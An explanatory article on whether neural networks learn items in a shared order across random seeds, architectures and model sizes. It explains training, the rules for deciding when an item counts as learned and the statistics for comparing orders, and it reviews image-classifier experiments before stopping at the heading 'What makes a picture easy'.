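# Do neural networks learn things in the same order? Agreement across random seeds, architectures and model sizes

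## What is meant by the order in which a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a body of data. The network gets some things right earlier than others. Partway through training, an image classifier (a network that assigns labels to pictures) may label most photographs of aeroplanes correctly but still confuse cats with dogs. A language model may use the right verb form after a plural noun well before it can add two numbers. A network's learning order is the sequence in which it comes to get such things right. Researchers compare these sequences across networks that differ in their random starting point, design, training data or size to find out how much of the order depends on the particular network.

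### How training works

A network's adjustable values are called weights, or parameters. Its architecture determines how the weights combine with an input to produce an output. Convolutional networks are a common architecture for images. Most language models are transformers, but some use other architectures, such as state-space models.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The training text doesn't need to be labeled by hand, because it already contains the correct next token at every position. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of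 1 gives 0. The loss is the average penalty over many positions. Image classifiers commonly use the same formula, with the correct label in place of the correct token.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. A training step computes the gradient and moves every weight a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

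new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that controls how far each step goes. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be too slow, so each step uses a small set of examples, called a batch. One full pass through the data is an epoch. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps (Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*).

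Image classifiers often train for dozens or hundreds of epochs, so epochs are a natural unit for measuring their progress. Large language models may go through their text only about once, so their progress is usually measured in steps or tokens processed. For example, the models in Pythia, an openly released family of language models, train for 143,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). That is about 2.1 million tokens a step and 300 billion in all.

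A finished network doesn't show the order in which it learned things, so researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They can load and test each one as if training had stopped there. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Researchers cannot tell which of two skills came first if both appear between consecutive checkpoints, such as those at steps 3,000 and 4,000.

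For language models, people often report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average loss equals that of guessing uniformly among ten tokens. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/100. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 100. If the tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/10, the word still has a probability of 1/100, but the perplexity per token is 10.

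Comparing networks by loss therefore requires the same test text and, ideally, the same tokenizer. This also matters when comparing models from different developers, for which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure. OpenAI published measurements with that proposal that cover 13 models on one fixed set of code held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses these measurements.

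Loss is an average, though, so it can hide large changes in individual skills. A skill might matter for only one token in a thousand. If the probability of the right answer on those tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the model has gone from nearly useless to reliable at that skill. But the overall loss has dropped by only about 0.0045, which is too little to notice on a plot of the whole run. The order of learning therefore has to be measured separately for each item.

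### What a random seed changes

Training uses random numbers, which a computer generates from a random seed, a number that determines the entire sequence. The seed mainly sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. In some set-ups, such as the one in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), these are the only two random elements. Image training usually adds random flips and crops of the pictures, and some methods switch off random parts of the network during training. These elements can have separate seeds, so an experimenter can, for example, vary the data order while keeping the starting weights fixed.

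Changing the seed does not change the architecture, the dataset, the code, or settings such as batch size and learning rate. It can, however, change how the data is divided into sequences. The Pythia software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so, as van der Wal and colleagues point out, a different seed produces different sequences as well as a different order. Some randomness is also not controlled by any seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, note that common graphics-card software gives very slightly different results from one run to the next unless the user accepts slower training.

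*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) describes the architecture and training procedure as together defining a probability distribution over possible models. Each seed draws one model from that distribution, so on this view a single training run is a sample of size one.

Two draws end with very different weights, even if their starting points barely differ. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount that the computer's number format allows, and the final weights were still very different. The change slightly alters the next gradient, which slightly alters all the weights, and the difference compounds with each step. A single-layer model does not behave this way under suitable training, because its loss has one low point and training leads back to it. A deeper network's loss has many low points,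 and nothing pulls a run towards the one that another run reached. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found most of this sensitivity early in training, while Summers and Dinneen, who measured it differently, saw it fade only gradually.

Two networks with different weights can behave identically. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many such symmetries. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Symmetry doesn't account for every difference between seeds, which usually also differ in some of their answers. But because of it, comparing raw weights number by number reveals very little about whether two networks have learned the same things. It makes more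 sense to compare what the networks can do at each checkpoint, or to compare parts that do the same job, wherever they sit in the network.

### Examples, skills and circuits

"The same order" means nothing until one says what is in order, and the literature uses the phrase for items of quite different sizes.

The smallest item is a single example, such as one photograph in a dataset. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) study which examples networks classify correctly first.

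A skill is broader than a single example. Plural agreement in English, for instance, is the ability to prefer "the keys to the cabinet are" over "the keys to the cabinet is". Testing it takes many sentences, because a model might get any one of them right by luck or by having memorized the phrase. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) is about skills like this.

An item can also be a structure inside the network, such as a circuit, which is a group of connected components that together do an identifiable job. The best-known case involves attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once in a text, an induction head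 makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". To find out when a circuit formed, researchers have to look inside the checkpoints or rely on a behaviour they trust as a sign of it.

Models that match at one of these levels may differ at another. Two models can both score 80% on a hundred sentences that test grammatical agreement but fail on entirely different sets of twenty, so they match on the skill but differ on individual examples. Two models might also acquire the same skill at the same moment through different circuits. Evidence about how models learn pictures is therefore only suggestive about how they learn grammar, and evidence about grammar is only suggestive about attention heads.

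### Order, timing and position on the loss curve

People who say that networks learn "in the same way" may mean that they learn the same items first, that they learn each item at the same step or token count, or that they learn each item at the same loss. These claims are easy to confuse, and the differences affect how each can be used.

The learning time of an item is the step, token count or loss at which it counts as learned under a stated rule, such as the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%. Some papers call this the emergence time. In an invented example, two runs train the same language model on the same data, but run B uses a lower learning rate.

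| Skill | Run A, step | Run A, loss | Run B, step | Run B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word from earlier in the text | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| Plural agreement | 4,000 | 3.8 | 5,000 | 3.8 |
| Capital cities | 10,000 | 3.3 | 25,000 | 3.3 |
| Two-digit addition | 40,000 | 2.9 | 60,000 | 2.9 |

Both runs learn the skills in the same order but at different steps. No single factor converts one run's steps into the other's, because run B takes twice as long as run A to learn the first skill, a quarter longer to learn plural agreement and two and a half times as long to learn capital cities. In this invented example, each skill is also learned at the same loss in both runs, but a shared order doesn't require that. If run B had learned capital cities at a loss of 3.5, the order would still have been the same, but the losses would not have matched.

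If two runs learn every item at the same step, they must learn the items in the same order. The same is true if they learn every item at the same loss, as long as the loss keeps falling. Shared order is therefore the weakest of these claims.

Token count is usually a fairer basis than step count for comparing models, because batch sizes differ. A thousand steps on batches of two million tokens cover four times as much text as a thousand steps on batches of half a million. Comparing models of different scale is harder. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a model, or the amount of data and computation used to train it. If two models differ in parameters but train on the same text, the larger one will usually have the lower loss after a given number of tokens. When it does, the two models cannot learn an item at both the same token count and the same loss, so researchers have to measure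 which of the two, if either, matches.

### What a shared order would allow

Training a large language model can cost millions of dollars. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers monitor these runs mainly through the overall loss and occasional benchmark scores, which give little help in identifying why a model performs poorly. A low score on mathematical word problems, for example, might come from weak arithmetic, planning or reading.

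If the order stays the same from seed to seed, a finding from one run reflects the architecture and the data, so a researcher who can train only one model can still draw general conclusions. Developers could also check a run against a known order. If a model has learned later items in the order but not an earlier one, something is probably wrong with its data or its training.

The greater benefit would be using small models to predict what large ones will learn. Small models are cheap enough to train many times, with checkpoints saved as often as needed. If large models follow the same order, a small model's record shows what a large one will learn next. Whether it also shows when that will happen depends on which of the stronger claims holds. If only the order is shared, a developer whose model has just learned capital cities could expect addition next without knowing whether it is a day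 or a month away. If models also learn each skill after the same number of training tokens, the developer could predict the date directly. If they instead learn each skill at the same loss, the developer could predict the date indirectly through scaling laws, the empirical formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. Liu and colleagues note that these formulas do not predict which skills a model has at a given loss.

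A small model's record covers only what that model learns. Suppose that a smaller version of the model in the table stops improving at a loss of 3.1, after learning word repetition, plural agreement and capital cities, in that order. Its record matches the larger model's up to that point, but nothing in it indicates that addition comes next, or that there is a next item.

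## How to tell when something has been learned, and how to compare two orders

A network rarely goes straight from getting an item wrong to getting it right for good. It may label a photograph correctly at epoch 3, get it wrong from epoch 4 to epoch 9, and then get it right until training ends. The photograph's learning time is 3 if the rule is to take the first correct answer, and 10 if the rule is to take the epoch after which the answer stays correct. Two models can learn items in the same order under one rule and in conflicting orders under another.

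### Rules for a single example

Hacohen and colleagues choose the later date, epoch 10, because they count an example as learned at the epoch from which the network always classifies it correctly. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, use a similar rule, but they compare each answer with the network's own final answer instead of the correct label. A picture that the finished network mislabels therefore also has a learning time, which is the epoch from which the network always gives that wrong answer. Under both rules, a single late error can greatly delay the learning time. If a network classifies a picture correctly from epoch 3 onward except for one error at epoch 98, the learning time is 99 instead of 3.

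Baldock and colleagues adapted their rule from *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018), whose main measure is the number of forgetting events. A forgetting event is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one between two consecutive checks of an example. Checking every example after every training step would take too much computation, so Toneva and colleagues checked each one only when it came up in a batch, which makes their counts lower bounds. In all five of their runs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, the network learned the same 15,628 pictures and never forgot them.

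To see how much forgetting happens by chance, Toneva and colleagues shuffled the gradients from a real run and used them as random updates. Under these updates, a network forgot any one example at most twice, so a high forgetting count reflects something about the example. The count doesn't measure when the example was learned, though. Its rank correlation with the first time the network got the example right was only 0.56, so the network gets some examples right early but keeps forgetting them.

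One network's record is noisy, and Hacohen and colleagues deal with this by pooling many networks of the same architecture. They train N networks for e epochs each and calculate the share that classify example x correctly. They call this share the TP-agreement, for "true positive":

TPa(e, x) = (number of networks that classify x correctly after e epochs) / N

The accessibility score is the average of this share over a set S of training lengths:

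accessibility(x) = (1 / |S|) × Σ TPa(e, x), summed over every e in S

Suppose that two of ten networks recognize a picture after 1 epoch, nine after 10 epochs and all ten after 50. The TP-agreements are 0.2, 0.9 and 1, and their average, the accessibility score, is 0.7. A picture with TP-agreements of 0, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 0.3, so it comes later in the order. But a score of 0.5 could mean either that every network learns the picture halfway through training, or that half recognize it from the start and the others never learn it. The separate TP-agreements distinguish these cases, since they jump from 0 to 1 in the first and stay at 0.5 in the second.

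Hacohen and colleagues trained a separate set of networks from scratch for each of seven training lengths, so the score describes an architecture rather than a particular run. The score is also fairly coarse, because 27 networks and seven lengths allow only 190 different values for ranking every picture in the dataset.

All these rules require a record of training. Baldock and colleagues also propose a measure, prediction depth, that requires only the finished network. A network processes a picture through a sequence of layers. At each layer, they find the 30 training pictures whose representations are most similar to that picture's and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer from which that label always matches the network's final answer. For an easy picture, this happens within the first few layers.

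Prediction depth correlates with learning time. In VGG16, a convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.70 on CIFAR-10 to 0.83 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so prediction depth is a rough substitute for learning time when no checkpoints exist.

For images, these measures at least tend to agree. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 forty times and compared many ways of scoring difficulty, including forgetting counts and the point in training after which an example stays learned. When scores were averaged over runs, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6, and a single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation.

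### Learning times from a loss curve

Right and wrong answers are a crude measure for language models. Many words could follow "She opened the", and a good model may give the actual next word a probability of only 0.2. Researchers therefore often track the loss on a particular token in a particular context. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to that loss:

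loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the training step, Δ is the size of the drop and λ is its sharpness. The learning time is τ, the centre of the drop. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss at step τ has fallen by half of Δ. Wang and colleagues allow Δ to be negative, so the curve can also describe a token that the model gets worse at predicting.

The centre of the curve is defined relative to the token's own drop in loss. If the loss falls from 9.0 to 8.6, the centre is at 8.8, even though the model still gives the right token a probability of only about 0.0002. A fixed cut-off at a loss of 5 would class this token as never learned. Wang and colleagues, however, keep a separate category for unlearned tokens.

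*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) averages a model's loss on each of 611 words over up to 512 occurrences and fits a sigmoid to the averages across training steps. The model's "age of acquisition" for a word is the step at which the curve crosses a cut-off.

Fitting a single sigmoid to a word's loss curve assumes that the loss drops only once. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that the loss tends to pause partway down, at about the level a model would reach by guessing from word frequencies alone. At that point the model has learned how common the word is but not which contexts it appears in. A single sigmoid fits such a curve badly and may put the learning time on the plateau, where the loss is changing little. The paper instead fits a double sigmoid, which has two drops, so a researcher has to decide which one counts as learning the word.

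### Thresholds on accuracy: a worked example

Researchers usually measure a skill by accuracy on a set of test questions. Liu and colleagues compare two rules for deciding when a model has learned a task. Under an absolute threshold, the model has learned the task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy passes a fixed level, such as 80%. Under a relative threshold, it has learned the task once its accuracy reaches a fixed share of its own best score on that task. The same rules work for circuits if we replace accuracy with a measurement of the network's internals, such as the prefix-matching score for induction heads.

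The following invented example shows how far apart the two rules can be. The numbers are accuracies in per cent at five checkpoints.

| Task | Strong model, checkpoints 1 to 5 | Weak model, checkpoints 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 90, 95, 98, 100, 100 | 40, 60, 85, 90, 90 |
| Plurals | 40, 85, 90, 95, 95 | 20, 40, 60, 82, 84 |
| Capital cities | 10, 40, 82, 90, 95 | 5, 10, 20, 50, 81 |
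| Addition | 0, 10, 30, 81, 95 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 |

At an absolute threshold of 80%, the strong model learns the tasks at checkpoints 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weak model learns the first three at checkpoints 3, 4 and 5. It never reaches 80% on addition, so addition is ranked last.

Under the relative rule, the threshold for each task is half of the model's best score on it. The strong model's thresholds are 50% for copying and 47.5% for the other tasks, and its learning times don't change. The weak model's thresholds are 45% for copying, 42% for plurals and 40.5% for capitals, which it reaches at checkpoints 2, 3 and 4. Its best score on addition is 5%, so its threshold is 2.5%, which it passes at checkpoint 1 with a score of 4%.

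Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. It replaces each learning time with its rank and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each task. With n tasks and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

| Task | Strong model's rank (both rules) | Weak model's rank, absolute | d² | Weak model's rank, relative | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Plurals | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
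| Capitals | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Addition | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 0 | | 12 |

The absolute rule gives ρ = 1 − 0 = 1, which is perfect agreement. The relative rule gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (4 × 15) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The whole difference comes from addition, which the relative rule ranks first for the weak model because that model never learns it.

Liu and colleagues found that agreement between real models is also lower with relative thresholds, and they suspect the same cause. Relative thresholds are still useful, because a small model that levels off at 78% on plurals has clearly learned something about them, yet under an 80% rule it would count as never having learned them. One remedy is to apply the relative rule only where a model's best score is well above chance. In the example, addition would then be ranked last for the weak model, and the correlation would return to 1.

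How much an absolute threshold shows also depends on the score a model would get by guessing. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%, so reaching a 50% threshold there is little evidence of learning, but it is strong evidence on a task that asks for a capital city.

### Correlation, agreement and chance

Spearman's correlation uses only ranks. Pearson's correlation uses the learning times themselves and measures how close they come to a straight-line relation:

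r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are an item's learning times in the two models, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. If a researcher records the weak model's addition as checkpoint 6, that model's learning times under the absolute rule are 3, 4, 5 and 6, and Pearson's correlation with the strong model is also 1. If the researcher instead records 100 for "never", Pearson's correlation drops to 0.79 while Spearman's stays at 1, which is a good reason to prefer ranks when some items have no real learning time.

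Neither correlation registers that the weak model learns every task at least two checkpoints later. That is fine for a question about order. It is a problem for the question of whether two networks get the same items right at a given moment, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a different statistic for that, Cohen's kappa. The idea is to count the items that both networks get right or both get wrong, and then to allow for the overlap that would arise by chance. If the networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their errors independently,

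expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two networks' errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 when the networks fail on exactly the same items. Two networks that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of items by chance. If they actually match on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, so their errors overlap much less than "90% agreement" implies.

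Kappa can understate how similar two learning orders are when the networks differ in accuracy. Suppose one network gets 90% of items right, another gets 60% right, and the stronger one gets right every item that the weaker one does. A shared learning order would produce this result if one network were further along. The two match on 70% of items and would match on 58% by chance, so kappa is only 0.12 / 0.42 = 0.29. When Hacohen and colleagues compare architectures, they avoid this problem by choosing epochs at which the two accuracies are within one percentage point of each other.

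Hacohen and colleagues also build a chance baseline for whole groups of networks, using random lists of right and wrong answers with the same accuracy as the real networks. If 20 networks, each 60% accurate, made independent errors, most pictures would have a TP-agreement (the share of networks that classify the picture correctly) near 0.6, and all 20 networks would be right on about 0.004% of pictures. If the networks agreed completely, TP-agreement would be 1 for 60% of pictures and 0 for the rest. To place real results between these extremes, they calculate kurtosis − skewness² − 1 for the distribution of TP-agreements, which is 0 for a perfect split into two values and 2 for a bell curve.

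For a rank correlation, the corresponding check is a permutation test, which shuffles one of the orders many times and counts how often the shuffled version matches the other order at least as well as the real one does. The four tasks in the worked example are too few to establish much, because they have only 24 possible orders and a correlation of 1 would occur by chance once in 24 tries.

### What distorts a comparison

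Widely spaced checkpoints can change the result even when the models stay the same. Suppose we keep only checkpoints 2 and 5 of the worked example. Under the 80% rule, the strong model learns copying and plurals together at checkpoint 2, and capitals and addition together at checkpoint 5. The weak model learns copying, plurals and capitals together at checkpoint 5. Tied items share the average of the ranks they would have taken, so the strong model's ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, and the weak model's are 2, 2, 2 and 4. The short formula for ρ doesn't work with ties, but Pearson's formula on these ranks gives 0.58 instead of 1.

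Ties like these are common. Liu and colleagues tested 91 tasks on about 20 checkpoints per model, so several tasks must share a learning time. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* tests its models at about 200 points in training, with more of them early on, when models change faster. Toneva and colleagues break ties at random, which gives an arbitrary order to the thousands of pictures that a network never forgets.

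Items that neither model learns have the opposite effect and raise the correlation. Liu and colleagues put all unlearned tasks in one tied group at the end of the order, which is reasonable, but a large group can dominate the result. Suppose two models both learn the same five of ten tasks and never learn the other five. Spearman's correlation over all ten would be 0.72 even if the models learned those five in exactly opposite orders, and it would average 0.86 if the two orders were unrelated. Both values are high mainly because the models fail to learn the same tasks.

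The alternative is to leave out unlearned items. *Language acquisition* (2023) trained 48 small language models from different seeds and tested each on 96 probes of linguistic ability every 100 steps. It compared learning orders only on the 64 probes where all the models ended above chance. The correlation was 0.743 (p < 0.001, permutation test). This is better evidence of a shared order than the same correlation from a set with many unlearned items, but it applies only to the easier two-thirds of the probes.

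Models sometimes learn an item and then forget it. A rule based on the first success ignores the forgetting, while a rule that requires lasting success may put the item near the end of the order or leave it out. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), which follows a million individual tokens through five training runs, points out that averaging over many items can hide this forgetting. The paper gives each token separate scores for when the model acquires it and how easily the model forgets it.

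A model can pass a test by luck before it has learned the task, especially if the test is short. One with a true success rate of 75% will score above 80% on a 20-question test about 23% of the time, and a first-success rule treats the first such lucky score as the point of learning. As a check, Liu and colleagues tried a version of their rule that requires a score to hold for three consecutive checkpoints. This excludes many lucky scores, but it makes the result depend more on the spacing of checkpoints.

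Even with thousands of items, one run is a poor guide to the position of any single item. Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.892 between forgetting counts from two single runs, and 0.976 between totals from two sets of five runs. But when Kwok and colleagues compared rankings from two sets of five runs, the median picture moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. On CIFAR-10 that is 1,500 to 5,000 places. The correlation over a whole dataset can be high even if pictures of similar difficulty change places, as long as easy and hard pictures stay far apart. Scores also tended to vary more from run to run for harder pictures.

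This kind of noise also limits how well any two orders can match. If two runs of the same architecture correlate at 0.89, a correlation of 0.85 between single runs of different architectures is close to the most one could expect. A comparison across architectures or sizes therefore needs both a seed-to-seed figure and a chance baseline for reference.

The distortion that is hardest to deal with comes from items that every network gets right or every network gets wrong. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of one convolutional network on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing the architecture, optimizer, data order or another setting each time. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the test images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the images were equally difficult, 13 independent networks with the same accuracy, about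 69%, would all be right on less than 1% of them. Kappa between the variants was about 0.7 whichever setting was changed. Eleven much more varied networks produced a similar split.

Meding and colleagues then removed the trivial and impossible images and calculated kappa on the rest. Kappa fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They conclude that the dataset produces most of the agreement and hides real differences between networks. The test is somewhat harsh, because it removes images on the grounds that the networks agree on them. With only two networks, only disagreements would remain. Meding and colleagues reply that, with many networks, any pair could still have agreed on the remaining images. Where kappa fell to about zero, the pair agreed on those images no more often than independent networks would.

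The objection is weaker for learning order than for final answers. Two networks that both end up right on an easy image may have learned it at different times, one at epoch 2 and the other at epoch 60, so trivial images can still help show whether the orders match. Images that neither network ever learns don't help with this, and a correlation that includes many of them has the same weakness as the ten-task example.

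## Image classifiers: which pictures are learned first

The most direct way to look for a shared learning order is to train many networks on the same images and record which images each network classifies correctly as training goes on. Hacohen and colleagues did this on ImageNet with three convolutional architectures. They trained 27 ResNet-50s and 6 DenseNets, which are both strong designs, and 22 AlexNets, which are an older and weaker design. Each network had its own random starting weights and random batches.

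### Many copies of one network

Before training, the 27 ResNets classify pictures at random, so each picture's TP-agreement (the share of networks that classify it correctly) is close to chance. Within a few epochs, the pictures split into two groups. All the networks classify a small group correctly, and all of them misclassify most of the rest. Accuracy then rises because pictures move from the second group to the first, with few in between at any given epoch. If networks of the same accuracy were independent, the distribution of TP-agreement would instead have a single peak that moves slowly towards higher values.

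When the networks misclassify an ImageNet picture, they mostly give it the same wrong label, even though ImageNet has a thousand labels. Hacohen and colleagues found this by computing, for each picture, the largest share of networks that give it the same label, right or wrong.

Networks can share an order even when they train on different pictures. Hacohen and colleagues split the training set of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, into 60 parts of 1,000 pictures and trained separate groups of networks on them. The groups learned a shared set of test pictures in almost exactly the same order. The order therefore reflects the kind of data rather than the particular training pictures. The two-group pattern also survived changes of optimizer, learning rate, activation function and batch size (from 1 to 2,500). It also appeared in a text task, in which networks sorted questions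 from a programming forum by programming language.

Some of this early agreement depends more on a picture's class than on the picture itself. In a set of small mammals with five classes, the networks used only some of the labels at first, and every picture they all got right early on came from one of two classes. A network that labels almost everything "rabbit" gets the rabbits right whatever they look like. If all the networks overuse the same labels at first, they will agree on many pictures even if the same pictures aren't easy for all of them.

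### From one architecture to another

Hacohen and colleagues had the ResNets and the AlexNets vote separately on each picture, at epochs where the two groups had matching accuracy, and counted the pictures that both groups got right. That number grew steadily, while the number that only one group got right stayed low. The AlexNets stopped improving at about 60% accuracy. The ResNets went on to about 80%, first learning the pictures that only the AlexNets had got right and then ones that the AlexNets never learned.

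A picture's accessibility score is its TP-agreement averaged over all of training. The architectures' rankings of the pictures by this score correlate as follows.

| Networks compared | Pictures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| DenseNet and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
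| VGG-19 and a cut-down VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| VGG-19 and a cut-down VGG | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |
| Cut-down VGG and a smaller version of it | Small mammals | 0.82 |

The first row is the seed-to-seed baseline. Changing from ResNet to DenseNet barely lowers the correlation from that baseline, while changing to AlexNet lowers it substantially, to 0.87, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unshared. Some of that gap may come from pictures that AlexNet never learns, since they can be ranked by when ResNet learns them but not by when AlexNet does.

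AlexNet is weaker than ResNet-50 but has about 60 million parameters, more than twice as many. The result therefore applies to strong and weak networks, and doesn't show whether small and large networks of the same design learn images in the same order.

Hacohen and colleagues also removed every non-linear operation from the cut-down VGG, leaving networks that can only compute weighted sums of the pixels. These linear networks reached 43% accuracy on the small mammals, against 56% for the original networks. Even so, the pictures that the original networks learned first were roughly the ones that the linear networks could learn.

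All of these networks are convolutional, apart from the ones for text. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over a picture, while a fully connected network treats every pixel position separately. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) compared both kinds across 142 combinations of architecture and training method on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified a given picture correctly. Convolutional networks agreed on the learning order much more with one another than with fully connected networks, and they agreed even more within a subtype. The shared order seems to weaken as designs become less alike.

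### Where the agreement stops

Hacohen and colleagues tested whether gradient descent produces a shared order on any data by looking for data on which that order disappears. They generated Gabor patches (small, blurred patches of stripes) in 12 classes that differed in colour and stripe angle, with some overlap between classes. One hundred convolutional networks learned the task about equally well, but the distribution of TP-agreement had a single peak for most of training because different networks were getting different patches right. Gradient descent on a convolutional network is therefore not enough to produce a common order, although the two-group pattern partly returned on the test pictures at the end of training.

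In their second synthetic task, each "picture" was random noise, a list of 3,072 random numbers. The numbers averaged 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single number gives almost no information about the class, so a network has to add up many of them. Fully connected networks learned these examples in orders that looked completely independent of one another. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that real datasets have a common structure that their synthetic ones lack.

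*Trivial or impossible* helps narrow down what that structure is. Meding and colleagues also made pictures of pure noise, but with 100 classes that differed in how widely the pixel values spread. The standard deviation was 1 in class 1, 2 in class 2, and so on, so neighbouring classes become harder to tell apart as the numbers rise. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is 0.32 per pixel value between classes 1 and 2, but only 0.0004 between classes 50 and 51. Networks trained on these pictures did agree on which ones they got right. Meding and colleagues looked at final answers rather than learning order, but their result suggests that having some classes much easier than others may be enough to produce agreement, even in a dataset that doesn't look natural.

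Hacohen and colleagues' third control kept real pictures but shuffled the labels, so a photograph of a squirrel might be labeled "rabbit". The networks memorized all the labels, and TP-agreement again formed a single hump. If the order came from the pictures alone, for example because some are sharper or simpler, the networks should still have shared it after the shuffle. This suggests that a shared order requires labels that match the pictures in a way a network can generalize from.

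Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, found the opposite. They trained five networks at a time on CIFAR-10 and used a stricter measure:

agreement = (pictures that all the networks get right) / (pictures that at least one network gets right)

If five networks are each 80% accurate, their agreement can range from 0, if each fails on a different fifth of the data, to 100%, if they all learn exactly the same pictures. It would be about 33% if their errors were independent. Agreement between real networks was clearly above the minimum throughout training. This was also true with random labels, though agreement rose more slowly. Pliushch and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pictures is enough to produce a shared order.

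The two teams used different pictures and architectures, and their disagreement may be partly about how strong the shared order is. Hacohen and colleagues' bimodality score is 0 for a perfect split into two groups and about 2 for independent networks. With random labels, it fell as low as 1.07 on the training pictures. That is far from the scores for real labels but also well below 2, so the networks may have shared a weak order that Hacohen and colleagues counted as none.

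In their last control, Hacohen and colleagues kept the data and changed the learner. They used AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by combining simple ones, here up to 100 linear classifiers, and becomes more accurate as it adds them. The order in which AdaBoost learned CIFAR-10 pictures had a correlation of only 0.35 with the order for convolutional networks. When AdaBoost used features from a network already trained on ImageNet, it became far more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine the order.

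AdaBoost is an unusual choice for this test, though, because each new classifier concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, which turns the method to hard examples early. Other simple methods seem to behave more like networks. Pliushch and colleagues cite work by Mangalam and Prabhu in which networks first learned the examples that random forests and support vector machines, two common non-neural methods, classify correctly. So the order may not be unique to neural networks, even though some other learners have a different one.

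In all these experiments, the networks saw their training pictures in random order. Wu and colleagues also tried other orders. They scored each CIFAR-10 picture by how reliably networks classify it when it is left out of their training data. They then trained networks on only a fifth of the pictures for the first 80% of training, and on all of them after that. When the fifth contained the easiest pictures, the learning order stayed close to the usual one. When it contained the hardest, the networks learned hard pictures sooner and the correlation with the usual order dropped sharply. Withholding the easier pictures for that long is a drastic change to training, but it shows that a developer who controls what a network sees can override the usual order.

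### What makes a picture easy

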